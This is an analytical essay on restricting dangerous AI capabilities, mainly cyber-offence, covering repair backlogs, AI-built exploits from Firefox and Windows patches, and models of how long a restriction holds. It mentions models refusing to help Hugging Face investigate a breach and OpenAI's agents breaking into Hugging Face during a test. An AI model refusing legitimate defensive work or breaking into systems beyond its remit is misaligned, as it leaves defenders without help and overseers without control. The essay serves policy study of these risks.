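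Toner opposes indefinite attempts to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, because any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She imagines that building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. She favours modest delays, combined with large, urgent projects to prepare.

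*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what such projects can do. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, governments can make attempts riskier by improving detection and prosecution. The grid's operator can repair flaws so that attempts fail, and hospitals can install backup generators so that a successful attack does less damage. The paper recommends releasing models in stages to leave time for this work, but warns that societies can be slow to act, as they were with smoking, where they took decades to respond after its dangers were widely understood.

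### Comparing the window with the defence

Suppose a defence takes *D* months from the start of work until it protects people. Let *W* be the exclusivity window, and *A* any earlier warning that lets the work begin before the window opens. The defence is ready in time if

*D* ≤ *A* + *W*

A hospital can install a generator without a new AI model, so *A* could be years. If only the restricted model can find a particular flaw, *A* is zero and the whole repair has to happen within *W*. Of Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer, better forecasts of dangerous capabilities raise *A*, and slowing the spread of those capabilities raises *W*.

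Most defences offer some protection before they are complete. A software maker that has fixed half the serious flaws in its products when the window closes is safer than one that has fixed none, so it also matters how much of the work is finished by then. Toner adds that defenders could lose the window altogether if someone discovered a technique that made already published models much better at hacking.

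### What Glasswing found and fixed

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 400 of them. The update did not give the total number that the partners had fixed.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, while the older Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. The new model was only part of the reason. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the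 team had also greatly improved how it directed the models and filtered their results.

Repairs to open-source software have gone much more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Claude models find in such software, separate from the partners' 10,000.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
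| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The open-source reports are separate from the partners' 10,000, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts them as part of that total and concludes that less than 1 per cent of it had been patched by May. The partners' repair rate therefore can't be determined from these figures. Mozilla's was high, but Mozilla controls its own code and had been working on the problem since February.

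The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since released more details, but some of them conflict. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard showed 421 patches while Anthropic's detailed ledger showed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws.

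He also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Outside firms had earlier agreed with Claude's serious ratings more often, in 62.4 per cent of the cases they checked. Far fewer repairs are therefore probably urgent than Claude's ratings suggest.

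The figure of 421 patches comes from the dashboard's 26 August update, two days before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic had by then listed 26,153 candidate flaws, so maintainers had patched 1.6 per cent of them. Many of the others may be harmless or false alarms, but nobody had checked most of them.

Z.ai has a similar backlog. Axios reports that the company claims its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 on 18 August, of which 53 had been disclosed and 2,383 were under embargo. It listed 1,097 of them as high or critical. One security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56 per cent of the total, and two university laboratories and NSFOCUS had submitted much of the rest, so the ledger records a joint programme and is a poor measure of the model alone. The 53 disclosures are also not a count of repairs,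 because an embargo normally keeps the details secret while maintainers prepare a fix, and some of the embargoed flaws may already have a patch.

### Why finding outruns repair

A developer can find more flaws by running more copies of a model, but repairing them still depends on people. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a fix that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it. Six outside firms check candidate flaws for Anthropic. By November they had reviewed 6,376, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94 per cent of them. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

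Maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that his team's processes were "bursting at the seams". He was tempted to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret while they were being fixed, because he assumed anyone else with a model could find them too. Coopersmith (2026), in a reply with the same title, wrote that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several important internet servers seemed to agree.

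A backlog grows whenever reports arrive faster than repairs. If maintainers receive *a* reports a day and complete *r* repairs, a backlog that starts at *B*(0) reaches

*B*(*t*) = *B*(0) + (*a* − *r*)*t*

after *t* days. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's reports rose by about 21 a day and patches by about 3.2. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws went from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and it says it misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement.

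Companies can patch flaws faster when they own the code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, about 100 a day. Opus 4.7 was publicly available, so these repairs did not depend on restricted access.

The software industry's customary deadline also limits how much can be fixed in a short window, because finders usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while the maintainer works on it. The window for Mythos Preview lasted 143 days, so maintainers had a full 90 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 only for flaws reported in the first 53 days, by 30 May. Anthropic sent roughly two-thirds of its open-source reports up to November after that date. The 150 or so partners who could join from 2 June had at most 87 days before the release.

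By the simple test, one serious flaw that takes two weeks to patch can be fixed well within 143 days, but the open-source backlog would take far longer. Extra months of restriction would achieve more if developers also paid people to review and repair flaws.

### From a published fix to a working attack

A finished patch can help attackers, because the change to the code shows where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes were available to users. It succeeded against all six releases between 17 September and 26 October, at roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours to develop. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

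Each attack also needed a flaw that was not yet public. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, released on 27 October, after Epoch AI warned the company. The same approach failed against Chrome even though the researchers spent about $100,000, but a stronger model might succeed. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* points out that the researchers had prepared the test environment, so the result doesn't mean that any user could repeat the attack.

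Anthropic had found the same danger in June with its restricted model, Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The study tested only the browser's JavaScript engine, whereas Epoch AI's attacks worked against the complete browser. Mythos Preview also built 8 exploits from 21 Windows patches, all within 18 hours, according to SecurityWeek.

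| Software | Time a model needed to build an exploit | Time a fix takes to reach users |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 12 to 48 hours (GLM-5.3) | 19 days from public fix to release (median) |
| Windows | Up to 18 hours (Mythos Preview) | 7 days to reach 90% of a company's enrolled devices; forced restart on day 11 |

With a 19-day gap, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit can use it for 17 days before the fixed version comes out. People who update late are exposed for longer. Human attackers have become quick too. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes two flaws in open-source programming tools. Attackers exploited one 20 hours after disclosure and the other in less than 10 hours.

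To stay ahead of attackers, a software maker would have to get fixes to most users within about a day of making the code public, or keep the code private until the update is ready. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly, but this helps much less if a model can work from the public code change alone. Epoch AI urges developers to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, and to avoid publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws.

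Automatic updates can get close to a one-day target on phones and home computers, but many firms take weeks or months to install patches because they test them first. Hospitals and factories may also be unable to restart a machine at short notice. These organisations need protections that work before a patch arrives, such as separating important machines from the internet. They could have started long before April, since this doesn't require a restricted model.

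### What months can achieve in biology

Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many germs, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert. Most would take years to put in place, but the best available guess for the lag in biology is 4 to 10 months.

Covid-19 shows roughly how long a vaccine takes. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine about eleven months later, in December. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating billions of people took much longer. The developers also knew which virus they were targeting and could draw on years of research into related ones. People preparing for an AI-assisted attack would not know which germ to expect, so they would need a vaccine that works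 against many. Researchers have tried for decades to make a universal vaccine for flu alone, without success.

Screening DNA orders requires less new science but a lot of cooperation. A supplier that already has screening software could tighten its rules within months. But a malicious buyer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, so the measure works well only if nearly every supplier adopts it, including those abroad. National rules can also be withdrawn. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 provided for such screening, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

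If restrictions last for months, a government could buy masks that factories already make, persuade the largest DNA suppliers to check more orders, rehearse its response to an outbreak and give vaccine researchers access to the restricted model. It could not expect to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine in that time. Buying masks is the most promising of these measures because every additional month adds to the stockpile, even if it is still too small when the restrictions end.

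Biological defence therefore depends far more on *A*, the early warning, than on *W*. In 2025 OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. A government that orders equipment or funds vaccines only after a developer restricts a model has wasted most of its preparation time.

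### Who pays for the restriction

Restrictions most clearly hurt defenders to whom the developer has not given access. After a breach in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use American models to help investigate. They refused, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2. An investigator has to examine the intruder's code and reconstruct the attack, and a safeguard may fail to distinguish that work from an attack. Vetting can solve this problem for people who apply in advance, but a company in an emergency may not have time for it.

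Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, as part of its case for GLM-5.3, argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, rather than to a limited number of closed-model users. Z.ai could gain customers from this argument, but Anthropic also expects far more organisations to need such tools than the 200 or so it had given access by the summer.

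Restricted access also gives partners an advantage over their competitors. A partner can repair its products before a smaller rival learns what the model can find, and a security company with access can build services that others can't match. Anthropic chose partners whose software many people depend on, which is a sensible way to reduce harm but also favours large companies. The developer who blogs as jyn notes that Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, both became paid products after an initial period of funding. An AI company that decides who may use a dangerous tool therefore also has a financial interest in that decision.

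Lawfare warns that government licensing could stifle innovation, and that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority may reward good relations with officials as much as safety. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that controls on nuclear weapons required inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and worked only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Copying model weights requires no comparable material, so long-term controls on AI would need closer monitoring of ordinary computer users, which would give more power to whoever does the monitoring.

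The growing lists of unrepaired flaws are also worth stealing. By November, Anthropic had reported more than 4,000 open-source flaws that still had no recorded patch, and Z.ai's partners had their own list. Publishing the model would not remove this danger, since anyone could then use it to compile such a list.

These losses continue for as long as the restriction does, while its benefit probably shrinks each month if defenders repair the most important flaws first. Another month of restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes to everyone without access. The best policy is therefore probably to widen access in steps. Organisations that can fix their own code and people investigating break-ins should get access early, because they can use the model without adding to the volunteers' backlog.

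### Whether attention is on the wrong models

Some critics think the debate over restricted models distracts people from the models that attackers can already download. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe wrote in June that attackers who used closed models had risked exposing their methods and targets in the provider's logs. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because attackers could download it. Meanwhile, the US government had forced Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5, so defenders had lost a better model that specialists monitored around the clock. Saxe wants the best models to reach defenders and the companies that build their tools, even if some attackers also get access through a monitored service.

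Events since then support part of his case. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. In August, according to Axios, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Anthropic also accepts that publicly available models can find many flaws, though it says they miss the most sophisticated ones.

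But Saxe's proposal would do less for open-source software, where more people looking for flaws would mainly produce more reports for the same volunteers to handle. Attackers with a monitored account on a Mythos-class model could also still do harm before anyone noticed. In May, Anthropic said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

Anthropic tells critics of restriction that a head start gives the most important defenders an advantage they would otherwise lack. A single repair can protect a huge number of people who have never heard of Mythos. For example, the model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers patched it before Anthropic released the details. Mozilla goes further, arguing that attackers have long benefited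 from flaws that only months of expert work could uncover, and that defenders can eventually win if finding such flaws becomes easy for everyone.

Firefox's experience challenges that optimism. Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview and made hundreds of repairs in April, yet a downloadable model broke six Firefox releases in a row that autumn. The attacks might have been cheaper or more numerous without those repairs, but nobody has measured the difference. The head start removed many flaws but did not make even a well-staffed early partner safe from the model that followed, partly because updates were delivered slowly.

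## A worked estimate of how long a restriction will hold

Suppose a developer restricts a new hacking capability and wants to know how likely the restriction is to hold until some later date. It holds as long as nobody has published an equivalent model, stolen the weights or leaked access through a partner. If these three routes are independent, the chance that it still holds after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *P*(no publication) × *P*(no theft) × *P*(no leak)

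where each *P* is the chance that the event has not happened by then. Every input in this table is illustrative.

| Illustrative input | Case A: followers publish | Case B: followers keep their weights closed |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of an equivalent | 50% chance within 6 months | 10% chance within 2 years |
| Theft of the weights | 5% chance a year | 5% chance a year |
| Leak through a partner | 10% chance a year | 10% chance a year |

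Six months is within the range of measured lags and close to the length of Mythos Preview's window. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the launch partners were already using that model in March, before Anthropic announced it. Counted from March, the window lasted 150 to 180 days, not 143.

### The two cases

In Case A, publication has a constant rate, so the chance that nobody has published halves every six months:

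*S*(*t*) = 0.5²*ᵗ* × 0.95*ᵗ* × 0.9*ᵗ*

The chance that the restriction still holds after six months is 0.5 × 0.975 × 0.949, or 46 per cent. Perfect security, with no thefts or leaks, would raise it only to 50 per cent.

In Case B, a 10 per cent chance of publication over two years is about 5.1 per cent a year:

*S*(*t*) = 0.949*ᵗ* × 0.95*ᵗ* × 0.9*ᵗ*

After two years the restriction has a 66 per cent chance of still holding, and perfect security would raise that to 90 per cent.

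| Chance that the restriction still holds after | Case A | Case A, perfect security | Case B | Case B, perfect security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 68% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 months | 46% | 50% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 year | 21% | 25% | 81% | 95% |
| 2 years | 5% | 6% | 66% | 90% |
| 5 years | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 35% | 77% |

Security therefore adds little while followers publish within months, and a lot once they stop publishing. The difference remains when both cases are compared at two years, where perfect security adds less than 2 percentage points in Case A and 24 in Case B.

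The reason is easier to see in terms of rates. If a route has a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that it has not ended the restriction after *t* years is *e* to the power −λ*t*, and the rates of independent routes add up. In Case A the rates are 1.386 for publication, 0.051 for theft and 0.105 for leaks, so publication would end the restriction about 90 per cent of the time. In Case B the publication rate is only 0.053, and theft or a leak would come first three times out of four. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a similar mathematical model to compare ways of releasing a dangerous AI model.

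Perfect security would lengthen the median window in Case A from 5.4 months to six. That gain of less than three weeks would hardly justify a large security budget on its own, but the same defences would also protect the developer's later models, and fewer followers may be willing to publish in some of those cases.

### When the case is uncertain

A forecaster won't know for certain which case applies, but can give Case A a rough weight of 60 per cent. That figure is the earlier estimate of the chance that somebody publishes within six months of a follower catching up, though it measures something slightly different. With the other 40 per cent on Case B, the restriction has a 64 per cent chance of lasting six months, 45 per cent of lasting a year and 29 per cent of lasting two.

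How long a restriction has lasted is also evidence about which case applies. If nobody has published after six months, the chance of Case B rises from 40 to 56 per cent, and after a year it reaches 72 per cent. A restriction that has lasted a year is therefore more likely to last another six months than a new one is to last its first six.

### Where the model misleads

The constant rate is unrealistic in the first few months. It gives an 11 per cent chance that someone publishes an equivalent in the first month, when a follower has barely had time to start. If publication in Case A were instead equally likely at any time between four and eight months, the median would still be six months, but the chance that the restriction held for three months would rise from 68 per cent to 96 per cent, and it could not last beyond eight months. The constant rate therefore probably understates how useful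 a restriction is for repairs that can be made quickly.

The routes are not independent either, and Commey acknowledges that the model excludes shocks that affect several at once. Theft becomes more tempting as the lag grows, so the theft rate should be higher in Case B. If the yearly chance of theft rose from 5 to 15 per cent, the chance of surviving two years in Case B would fall from 66 to 53 per cent.

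Shared suppliers have the opposite effect on the total, because one break-in can cause both a theft and a leak. If every theft were also a leak, multiplying the two chances would count those events twice, and the correct figure would be 73 per cent. One supplier can also expose many organisations. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October. In one of them, intruders used its own credentials to enter customer accounts, and in some cases reached partly built models.

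A leak to one actor is also different from publication. The illustrative rates for theft and leaks cover only serious cases, in which the capability reaches many outsiders. The chance that a state secretly steals the weights, or that somebody uses the model without permission, is much higher. In Case A, the restriction has a 55 per cent chance of holding over 143 days. If the chance of secret theft is 20 per cent and the chance of some unauthorised use is 65 per cent, the midpoints of the ranges suggested earlier, the chance that no outsider has had any access falls to 16 per cent. The 55 per cent figure suits a developer worried about criminals, but one worried about a particular intelligence service needs a separate estimate for that service.

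The theft rate depends on how many capable attackers try. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* estimates that there are over 100 state operations a year worldwide in the class just below the very best, each with about 100 people, up to $10 million and a year to work. One such operation a year against the model, with a 5 per cent chance of success, would produce the rate used here. Three a year, each with the same chance, would raise the yearly chance of theft to 14 per cent.

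Confirmed thefts are a poor guide to that rate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus (2026) gave a 7 per cent chance that somebody would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken OpenAI weights. That figure combines the chance of a theft with the chance that someone discovers and confirms it in time.

Lags also vary by domain, so the six-month median does not apply to every capability. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If so, a restriction on that skill would already be useless. For a capability with a ten-month median lag, a restriction would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting six months, instead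 of 46 per cent.

### A defence that needs three months

Some defences, such as fixing the most serious flaws in a widely used product and getting most users to update, take about three months. If defenders start on the first day, they have a 68 per cent chance of finishing in time in Case A and a 95 per cent chance in Case B. The more realistic spread of publication dates would raise the Case A figure to 96 per cent.

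Mosk's study suggests that large software makers can use such a window. It compares the companies in Project Glasswing, which had access to Mythos Preview, with Chinese technology companies, which could not get it. Relative to the Chinese companies, the Glasswing companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, so some of the benefit probably reached companies without access.

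Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. But the number of exploited flaws did not change in Mosk's comparison with large non-Chinese companies, so the share may have fallen only because more flaws were disclosed. The study is better evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers than that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose which companies took part, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

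Three months may be too short where there is already a backlog of repairs. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the number of reported flaws to keep rising for a long time, and notes a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were strained in October. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* supports giving the largest software makers early access, but warns that language models do best on software like their training data, which includes little of the code in factory control systems and medical devices.

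Commey gives a formula for defences whose duration is uncertain. If defenders finish at a constant rate μ and the restriction ends at rate λ, with no planned release date, the chance that they finish first is

μ / (μ + λ)

A defence that takes three months on average has a rate of 4 a year, which gives 72 per cent in Case A, close to the 68 per cent for a defence that takes exactly three months.

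### A defence that needs five years

Developing a vaccine against a broad class of germs, or replacing old control systems in power stations, might take five years. In Case A, the chance that the restriction lasts that long is less than one in 2,000, and perfect security would not raise it above one in 1,000. Commey's formula gives 11 per cent for a defence that takes five years on average, but that figure is misleading here because the formula assumes an 18 per cent chance that the whole project finishes in its first year.

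An early start helps more than security does. If governments had begun the work four years before the restriction, it would need to hold for only one year, and the chance of that is 21 per cent in Case A and 81 per cent in Case B. Without an early start, it would need to hold for five years, and the chance in Case B is 35 per cent, or 77 per cent with perfect security. The five-year figures assume that companies and governments keep the same publication policy throughout, which is a lot to expect.

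For the three-month defence, a restriction is worth imposing in both Case A and Case B if defenders can start at once and the burden on everyone else is modest. The developer should review it after three months and again after six. For the five-year defence, a restriction in Case A gives defenders almost nothing beyond time for partial measures. In Case B, strong security becomes a large part of the defence and justifies much more spending.

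A long window does not by itself justify a restriction. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 sets of invented inputs. Giving defenders a head start before publication did best in 31 per cent of them, and indefinite control in 18 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is best. Across those ranges, the benefits of wider access affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly adversaries could find a substitute.

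The inputs can change within weeks, as a current restriction shows. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. On Case A's inputs, the restriction would have a 46 per cent chance of lasting until early May 2027. But CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to admit every approved customer in its advanced security tier over the following weeks, which makes a leak more likely. OpenAI had also sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, which should shorten the time defenders need if the patches are good.

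### When to revise the estimate

| Sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| A new open-weight model matches the capability | Treat the restriction as over for that capability, and start a new estimate for anything the model cannot yet do |
| Developers or governments change their publication policy | Change the weights on Cases A and B |
| Someone confirms a theft | Raise the theft rate, and treat the restriction as over for the thief |
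| A new chip rule takes effect, or an old one ends | Change the time followers need to catch up |
| Running costs fall sharply | Add the people who can now afford to run a published model |
| Promised repairs arrive late | Lengthen the defence, and reconsider whether the restriction is still worth its cost |

The last two signs come from Commey, who recommends reviewing a release decision when either occurs.

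Publication policy can change faster than technical ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises governments that rely on open models to treat the availability of any one of them as a policy variable. The more limited Chinese releases of November are a reason to put more weight on Case B. Ding and Anderson also report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's economic planning agency said that month it was speeding up new AI safety standards. Cutting the weight on Case A from 60 to 40 per cent would raise the chance that the restriction lasts a year from 45 to 57 per cent.

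After a confirmed theft, the estimator needs to know who the thief is. A theft by criminals should also raise the estimated chance of publication. If the thief used a weakness that other developers share, the estimated theft rates for those developers should rise too.

A chip rule works more slowly. Commey points out that American controls may delay the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing one it has already trained. The forecast for the next few months should therefore stay mostly unchanged, but the estimated lag for later models should be longer. If the median in Case A rose from six months to nine, the restriction's chance of lasting six months would rise from 46 to 58 per cent, and its chance of lasting a year from 21 to 34 per cent.
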